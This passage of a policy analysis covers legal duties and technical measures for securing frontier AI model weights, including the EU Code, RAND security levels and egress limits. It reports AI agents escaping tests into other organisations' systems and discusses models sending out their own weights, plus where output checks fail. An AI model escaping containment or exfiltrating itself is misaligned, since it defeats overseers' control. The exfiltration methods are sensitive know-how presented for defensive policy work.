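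The remaining objectives are meant to check whether the defences work, and include simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, integrity tests of personnel, and a security team that responds to alerts. Independent outside reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company to judge its own competence. Illinois is stricter on this point because it requires a yearly outside audit.

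The Code qualifies several methods with the phrase "as appropriate", but limits this discretion by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could not skip confidential computing merely because it was expensive, but could argue that other measures made it unnecessary.

A company that departs from a recommended method must explain the departure in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report also covers the Security Goal, all the protections in place and how they meet the goal. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. The regulator therefore learns much more from the report than from the framework, which need only describe protections at a high level. But the report can arrive months after training begins, and the weights are worth stealing for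 much of that time.

### When protection starts and ends

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Code, a company should protect a model throughout its life, including during development, but may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the security measures as an example of something signatories may need time to implement. It commits the Commission to treating companies that fall short at first as acting in good faith, but does not specify when this treatment will end.

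Protection ends when the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It therefore still covers a model that customers can use only through an API, and a withdrawn model that the company keeps on its disks. This rule is clearer than California's, which uses the term "unreleased" without defining it.

The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Stealing such a model does the public little extra harm, but the comparison is difficult. A model might be worse than an open rival at most things but better at finding software flaws, and the Code does not specify which abilities count. Because the Code is meant to limit systemic risk, the sensible reading is that a model must be inferior in every dangerous respect before its developer may stop guarding it. Article 55 contains no similar exemption.

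### Models that developers publish on purpose

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must still notify it and take steps to ensure safety and security.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must guard them like any other model's weights until publication, so a leak a month before the planned release could still be a breach. The Code's security commitment stops applying once the weights are published, because they are no longer secret. A different commitment covers the decision to publish, and it allows a company to release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. One of the Code's suggested precautions is to hold the weights back at first and watch how people use the model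 through an API.

### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it is still bound by Article 55(1)(d) of the Act and has to prove that it complies by other means. It must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission warns that such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code.

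These advantages fall short of immunity. The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A formal European standard would give companies more protection, because under Article 55 a provider that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, and the Commission cannot impose a stricter version on them because it has to invite them to sign any update.

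On 9 September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model above the threshold, so the security commitment would not yet affect them. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes the security commitment in full. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation.

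### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, while a separate set of questions about security went to developers whom the Commission has not named.

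The Commission's security requests included questions about how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because her staff had already been in close contact with them. A company that received no request has therefore not necessarily satisfied the Commission.

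These requests are legally binding, and a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself, require changes, and in serious cases restrict the model in the EU. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that it was building its own secure test environments. If the Commission runs copies of the weights there, it will have to secure those copies too.

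Attention has since shifted from theft to AI agents escaping their tests. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Both companies replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone or published a decision on what "adequate" security means.

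The incidents raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model still under test, and the answer matters just as much for stolen weights. Some lawyers conclude that it does not apply, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

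That reading might work for an agent that attacks a European company, but it works badly for theft. If a foreign government stole a newly trained model two months before launch and used it quietly at home, the theft would have no visible effect on the EU market. On the official's account, the duty might then never have applied, even though the model was at its most valuable. The text offers decent support for the opposing view, that the duty applies before launch. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of a model, which would make little sense if nothing before launch counted, and recital 115 refers to the entire lifecycle. The question may well end up in court.

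### How the duty differs from the American clause

If a developer's security is weak but honestly described, the Commission could argue that the protection is inadequate, even before any theft. California would have to show that the developer had broken a promise. If the developer had signed the Code and implemented every security measure it lists, the Commission would find it awkward to call that protection inadequate, because it endorsed the Code. Of the American texts, only the FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, because the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could serve the same purpose as the Code does in Europe.

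Anthropic's admission that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders can have different consequences under California and EU law. In California, the admission creates no legal problem unless Anthropic's framework promised stronger security. But Anthropic has also signed the Code, which requires the Security Goal to cover insiders and makes no exception for sophisticated ones. The admission doesn't prove a breach, because the Code lets companies phase in their protections and Anthropic may have meant more capable insiders than the Code covers. Still, the Commission would have good grounds to ask for an explanation.

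The American laws make more information public than the EU's rules do. In the EU, signatories give the detailed account to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Customers and journalists who want to compare developers' defences will probably learn more from the frameworks published under California's law, even with redactions.

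## What counts as adequate security

Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act states how strong a developer's defences must be. A court or regulator judging whether protection was "adequate" or "reasonable" will probably look at similar companies' practices and published standards. It may also ask whether a missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

Matching the rest of the industry is a weak defence in the United States. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. By the same logic, a frontier developer could not excuse poor security by pointing to equally poor security at its rivals, though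 it could still argue that nobody yet knows how to do better.

Published standards matter because a word like "reasonable" can be too vague to enforce. In 2018 another appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a reasonable security programme, because it found that the order gave the company too little idea of what to do. A regulator enforcing a duty to secure weights would need a more specific standard, and the usual starting point is RAND's scale of five security levels.

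### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing more than 30 experts, including government security officials and staff of frontier AI companies. It first listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and found real attacks that had used the vast majority of them, mostly against other kinds of system.

Much of the list is ordinary hacking. An intruder can run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw, either one the company has not yet fixed or a "zero-day", which the software's maker does not know about. Intruders can also steal or guess an employee's credentials, or attack the login and encryption systems. Sometimes they can avoid the main defences by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal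 computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

Some attack routes exist only because the target is an AI model. The software used to build and run models is young and often insecure, and a carefully written prompt can make some models run code. An attacker can also try to work out the weights from the model's answers. The experts' views on this last method ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

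Other attackers get in through physical access to the building or through suppliers. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs about $180. Thieves broke into the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system. Disconnecting a network from the internet helps less than one might expect. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be isolated. An attacker may also listen in on conversations, read a secret key from a chip's electrical emissions, or send armed men.

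The last category is human intelligence, which covers bribes, threats, spies who apply for jobs, and investors who use their stake to demand access.

RAND scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for five classes of attacker. The weakest is one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with around a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for all but state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore them. The scores may be too low for states, because most of their best operations never become public.

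Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent encryption does little against an engineer who is allowed to decrypt the file.

### The five levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular updates, commercial security products |
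| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, supply-chain checks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outflow, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff |
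| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very strict limits on suppliers |

Under these definitions, a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but one could only "plausibly" claim that a system at the fifth level stops most of them.

SL1 and SL2 mostly require the company to apply well-known security practices thoroughly. SL3 assumes that the attacker already has something the company did not expect, such as a zero-day or an accomplice on the staff, so it reduces the number of places where an attack could succeed. The company keeps the weights in a central store, and the few people who still need them work through a restricted interface. An engineer testing a model, for example, can send it questions and receive answers but cannot read the file containing the weights. The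 company also has to check its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioning.

From SL3 upwards the company needs independent layers of defence, so that an attacker cannot reach the weights by exploiting one unknown flaw. RAND suggested two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the company also builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software, which may require changes to the layout of its data centres.

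RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, below even the limit of 50 in the earlier example. Others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. A court that called expert witnesses on whether giving 300 people access was reasonable would probably hear both views.

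### A bribed employee

The levels are easier to compare with one attacker in mind. Suppose a stranger pays an engineer to copy a model's weights. The stranger doesn't need to admit working for a foreign government or a criminal group. RAND pointed out that a recruiter can invent a story to suit the target, so an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear that the copy will help slow it down.

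At SL1, the company limits access to people who need it and keeps a log. If an engineer's job requires access to the weights, little prevents her from taking them out of the company except a rule that sensitive data must stay inside.

At RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2), an employee can no longer keep the weights on her laptop, because the company stores them only on servers. The company also logs sensitive actions and tracks copies, so it might later catch her if she steals the weights. But RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and called them one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached it.

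At Security Level 3 (SL3), an employee may not have access to the model weights. If she does, the interface should let her use the model without copying the weights, and sensitive operations need a second person's approval. Staff and software monitor for unusual behaviour, and outside testers pose as a corrupt employee to see how far they get. An outsider who has bribed one employee would still have to bribe a second person or find a flaw in the interface.

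At SL4, the company bans personal devices near the machines and uses hardware to limit how quickly data can leave. It also occasionally tests employees' integrity, perhaps by offering them a fake bribe.

At SL5, an employee can't enter the area where the weights are stored alone. The weights are kept on an isolated network, separate from the copies that serve customers, and the rules on moving data should prevent even authorised people from taking large amounts of it out. The company also provides personal protection for executives and employees who handle sensitive material, because an attacker who cannot bribe them may threaten them.

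The security level needed to stop an insider also depends on who is backing her. SL3 should stop a disgruntled engineer who acts alone or is recruited by an ordinary criminal gang. If an intelligence service gave her a zero-day exploit for the interface and a device to hide the theft, stopping her would take SL4 or SL5. A developer that promises protection against "insiders" without saying whether this includes insiders with a state's help leaves out the most important detail.

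### What the developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the components common to the 12 company safety policies it compares. The policies differ in whether they name an attacker. Several have changed since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared five of them with the EU Code.

Anthropic's standard was among the most specific. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a security standard for its more dangerous models that was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. Anthropic added the exclusion for insiders eight days before it released the first model to which it applied the standard. It has since replaced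 that version, but its August 2026 risk report acknowledged much the same gaps. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating them openly, but the timing of the exclusion shows how easily a company can change a voluntary standard when it is about to apply.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. On 28 May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* with a section on security. OpenAI (2026) presented the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the newer document is the company's framework under California's law, breaking a stricter promise in the older one might not violate the duty to comply.

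OpenAI tightened its security after concluding in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. It added isolated test environments and stronger encryption of weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

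By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut a whole computer cluster off from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models that continually try to break out. The barriers are meant to keep models in, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get weights out during training. This looks somewhat like RAND's isolated network, but it is probably well short of SL5, which also requires supervised access, trusted hardware and much else. The isolation also can't continue in the same form once customers start using a model online.

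Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole field, and Google argued that security at one company achieves much less if others do not match it. The argument is partly right, since a thief can go to the weakest developer with a comparable model, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the rest. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026 (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)).

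Meta did not specify a class of attacker in its July 2025 framework. For its most dangerous models, it promised to limit access to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The condition of commercial practicability gives Meta a lot of discretion. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state.

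None of these commitments promised protection against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

### Outside checks

Outsiders have very few ways to test the companies' claims. The best-known independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranked Anthropic first overall and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. But the index grades safety as a whole, so a good grade is poor evidence that a company's weights are secure.

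The estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The estimate is plausible, given what Anthropic has admitted about its own defences. But an SL3 rating reported in a newspaper may mean less than it seems to, because RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and two assessors could reach different results for the same company.

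Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to let federal agencies test their most capable models as much as 30 days ahead of release, partly to improve the models' security. The administration finalised a testing framework by early August but had not published it by mid-September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that it was therefore unclear what standards companies were supposed to meet. A confidential standard can still improve security, but customers and state regulators cannot use it to judge developers.

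On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and details of their defences against such theft. He warned that China's theft of an advanced model could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click, Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have published a reply by early December.

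An earlier request suggests that Khanna may get only partial answers. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about that summer's security failures. Both companies sent some information, but neither provided everything the members had asked for, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Companies can choose how much of such a letter to answer because it is not a subpoena. Khanna's questions are still good ones, because a count of attempted thefts would help legislators decide how much protection to demand, and nobody outside the companies and perhaps the intelligence agencies has one.

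### Towards an official standard

No American agency has yet turned RAND's levels into a binding standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the government's technical guidance, has come closest to the subject. In January 2025, its AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued voluntary draft guidance advising developers to manage the risk of model theft. A bill described by MeriTalk would require a federal playbook on securing advanced AI, in classified and public versions, and a hypothetical plan for protecting such systems in tightly controlled government facilities, including vetting staff.

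Work on SL5, the top level, is mostly engineering. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and recommended developing a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that would hold the weights and process requests without releasing them. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked such a device eighth among the most important projects in AI security. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into requirements that a developer could implement.

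*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are modelled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Examiners based inside the companies would check compliance, much as federal supervisors do at large banks.

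The hazard scale would measure how dangerous a model is, while RAND's levels measure how strong an attacker the defences can stop. A law could use both, for instance by requiring SL4 for any model above a certain hazard level. Companies already match security to hazard in their own frameworks, and the proposal would give that decision to the government. Its timetable looks optimistic, because the agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for applying them, although RAND's experts could not agree on what the higher security levels require.

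### AI-specific levels or established practice

Legislators could instead rely on existing security standards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, prefers established security practice to new AI-specific levels written into law. This view is reasonable because most protections against theft are the same for model weights as for bank records, and auditors already know how to check them. RAND acknowledged that a prescriptive list can divert a company's attention from its own weak points. A list in a statute could also be out of date within a year or two.

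Ohio law provides a model. Since 2018, it has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This gives companies a reason to follow standards that others keep up to date, and the state did not have to invent its own security levels.

General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework have moved away from fixed security levels and let each organisation decide what it needs. RAND has pointed out that this works less well for frontier weights, because a company that bears only part of the harm from a theft may prepare for weaker attackers than the public would want it to.

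The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, at least up to SL3. RAND's SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL4 includes the strictest federal security baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), defines five similar levels for protecting research ideas. The lower levels align closely with industry best practice, which RAND thinks most frontier developers might already be following. Research ideas need their own scale because a researcher can reveal a valuable technique in a short conversation without accessing the weights.

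Ordinary standards lack only a few of the measures on RAND's list, mainly interfaces that let people use a model without copying it, limits on how much data can leave, and confidential computing. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, also co-founded Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. That is a reason to have an agency such as NIST review RAND's levels before they become law.

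The best arrangement is probably for the law to specify the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop, and for an agency to keep an updated list of measures presumed to be enough. Established standards could supply most of that list. If the law didn't specify the attacker, a developer could follow every recognised standard and still have planned only for criminals. The EU has a version of this, but its minimum is only roughly SL3.

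### Cost, speed and the most capable states

Any company that can train a frontier model can afford the lower security levels. RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply above those levels, and the main burden may be lost time. Researchers work more slowly when they need a colleague's approval for sensitive operations and cannot bring their phones near the machines. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements were slowing its model releases. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about these measures, which hurt productivity and collaboration.

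Some of the work also takes years. A company can require multifactor login within weeks, but it cannot quickly rebuild its data centres or obtain chips from suppliers it fully trusts. RAND therefore advised developers that need to climb several security levels in a few years to begin the slowest measures before finishing the easier ones. A legal duty could encourage the same early start by setting a deadline for each level. A developer would then know in 2027 what it had to build by 2030, and a regulator could check its progress in between.

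No company can reliably withstand an attack by a top state today, and it may be impossible for any company to do so alone. A commercial model has to answer requests from the internet, so at least one copy of the weights must stay on a connected system. RAND exempted these copies from its most secure design and left for future research how to protect them to the same standard. Gekker and colleagues also concluded that no single company can handle state threats, and called for governments to share classified intelligence and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense.

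OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. It would extend the duty to companies that host models, which the American state laws do not cover. But a law that required SL5 immediately would in effect ban anyone from holding frontier weights. Some people would welcome a ban, and a legislature could choose one openly, but it would be a poor outcome if the legislature meant only to improve security.

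## Limiting how fast weights can leave

A copy of the weights that serves customers has to stay connected to the internet, but a developer can cap how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. Security specialists call this cap an egress limit. Weights are much larger than most secrets, such as passwords or pages of source code. A trillion-parameter model can fill about 1,000 gigabytes (GB), while a page of text that it writes for a customer takes up about three kilobytes. The cap can therefore let the model's answers through but make stealing the weights very slow.

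The cap works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have taken more than 10 GB over its network. This holds for an outside hacker, an employee using the network, and a model trying to send out its own weights.

### How long a theft would take

A short formula gives the time a thief needs:

days needed = file size ÷ (compression factor × undetected outflow per day)

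If a model's weights take up 1,000 GB and a thief can send out 10 GB a day unnoticed, the theft takes 100 days, or 10 days if the thief first compresses the weights to a tenth of their size. The amount a thief can send unnoticed each day cannot exceed the cap on outgoing data. It is usually well below the cap, because the model's answers to customers use up part of it and the thief has to hide the stolen data among those answers.

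The cap has to apply to the combined total leaving every place that holds a copy. If 20 data centres each allow 10 GB a day, a thief inside all of them can take a different part of the file from each and finish in five days instead of 100. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts thefts by speed. Some finish before anyone can react. Others take days or weeks, which gives a security team time to step in. The slowest take months or years, and by then the model may not be worth much.

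Slowing a theft helps the developer only if someone is looking for it. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, a ten-day theft succeeds about 60% of the time and a 100-day theft less than 1% of the time. If the daily chance is 0.1%, even a 100-day theft succeeds about 90% of the time.

### How small the file can get

The compression factor is the hardest part of the formula for a defender to know. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models must work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes by compressing two small open-weight models, retraining them briefly, and testing them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

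| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost very little when shrunk to a fourteenth of its size, and the retraining used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The larger model lost far more, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the two results are hard to compare.

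Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which goes beyond these results. They base the higher figures on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed close to the originals even at a 160-fold reduction, but they did not fully test whether that model still worked. A cautious defender should still plan for more than 14-fold compression, because larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure of closeness.

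They also estimated how long a theft from a service like GPT-4 would take. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, 200,000 customer accounts under the thief's control, and hidden data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, it would take 118 days, or less than four with the same compression. The 32-fold compression is an extreme assumption and would probably leave the thief with a noticeably worse model.

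Brown and colleagues tested three defences. The first, training a model so that its weights are harder to compress, raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%. That is a very small gain against a thief who can shrink the file 14-fold.

The second was to keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement, and judged the defence insufficient on its own. Their attack recovered a single layer with little effort but struggled with a whole model, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

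They preferred the third, a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. The watermark is cheap but helps only after a theft.

### Making the answers smaller

The less data a service has to send, the tighter its cap can be. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to compress a model's answers. The developer places copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, so the service has to send only the information needed to correct those predictions. Greenblatt thought a hundredfold reduction was plausible, though he was very unsure.

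Much of the other data does not need to leave. Customers' questions come in from outside, so the protected computers have no reason to send them back. The model's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside too. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on nearby computers that have their own limit on outgoing data.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes this further by proposing stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would never write to the customer. Instead, a weaker model would send it a few questions, receive very short answers, and write the full reply. Ten yes-or-no answers amount to ten bits, a little more than one letter of ordinary text. The customer would get a worse reply whenever a few short answers could not convey the stronger model's knowledge.

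Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out any theft except a physical one, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. He wrote that he was not a security expert, so these are rough guesses.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief under a tight cap can still hide stolen data inside answers that look normal, which is called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues tested a way for a developer to check that its outgoing answers are what the model would have written. They assumed that the thief controls the server running the model and can alter every answer before it leaves, and that an outside accomplice sends whatever questions would help. They also assumed that the thief cannot tamper with the logs or the separate checking server, or predict which answers that server will check.

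A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get the same token. The developer therefore logs each question, answer and seed, and the checking server tests a random sample. For each token in a sampled answer, the server uses the question and the logged text before that token to recalculate which token the model should have chosen, then compares it with the one that was sent. If the thief has changed words to carry hidden data, some tokens will not match the recalculated ones.

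Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. Only a small sample needs checking. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

Two runs can differ slightly even without tampering, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. This occasionally changes the chosen token. When the researchers sent one question to an OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95% of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation. With a small open-weight model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

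The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run is to produce each token and flags only the unlikely ones. The thief can still send a little stolen data by choosing among tokens the server would accept. The choice can carry one bit when the server would accept either of two tokens, and nothing when it would accept only one.

The researchers measured how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers, using four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, that means more than 200 days instead of about one.

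That comparison is with a thief who can fill the answers entirely with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use only a tenth of the text even without such checks. Against that thief, the improvement is probably a factor of some tens, which is still large.

The false-alarm rate is unclear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in the main text. The rate is per token, so in honest answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate would mean about one every 20 answers. A security team could probably work with the lower rate by looking for patterns across many answers, but the higher rate would be much harder to use.

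The tests also used ordinary prompts, and a thief might find ones on which honest runs vary more, leaving more room for hidden data. The researchers did not test the common technique of speeding up a large model by using a smaller one to draft its answers, though they expect their method to extend to it.

The check covers only the content of answers, not data hidden in the timing of messages, theft from backups or developers' machines, physical theft, or distillation. It also fails if the model writes out its own weights as its normal behaviour, because the checking server would then produce the same text.

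### Who says they use egress limits

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes these controls as more experimental than the other measures, many of which followed established practice. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. The limits were not yet that low, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for them.

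Anthropic said that setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. The company also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection. It requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, and lists nine kinds of control as examples. Egress limits are not among them, although the list may be incomplete. If a partner has no such limits, a thief could avoid Anthropic's by stealing the weights from that partner.

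OpenAI's barriers around its training clusters are stricter than a cap, but they do not show what limits apply when it serves a model to customers. Other developers may use egress limits without publicising them.

### An egress limit as a legal requirement

None of the American laws sets a figure for outflow, and the EU Code leaves the rate to the developer.

A regulator could instead set a minimum time, for example by requiring that sending a model's weights out over the network take at least 90 days. To turn that into a cap on daily outbound traffic, it would have to assume how small a thief could make the file. This assumption is better expressed in bits per parameter than as a compression factor, because some developers already store their weights in rounded form. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model shrinks to about 144 GB, so the cap would be 1.6 GB a day across all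 sites. At 0.1 bits, an extreme level that nobody has fully tested, the cap would be about 0.14 GB a day. The regulator could allow more traffic if a developer showed that checks on the model's answers left a thief able to use only a small share of that traffic.

An auditor could test compliance by trying to send out a file of random data as large as the compressed weights, and measuring how much gets through and how soon the security team notices. The auditor could also compare readings from separate meters on the outgoing cables. Redwood Research recommends several independent meters, some made with different hardware in case one contains a hidden flaw, and cables that physically cannot carry data above a set rate.

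Such a rule would be much easier to enforce than a duty to provide "adequate" security. But it would also need a time limit for detecting an attempted theft, because a cap without good monitoring only delays the thief. An agency should be able to update both figures as compression improves. The developer should report its exact alarm level in confidence, because a thief who knew the level could stay just below it.

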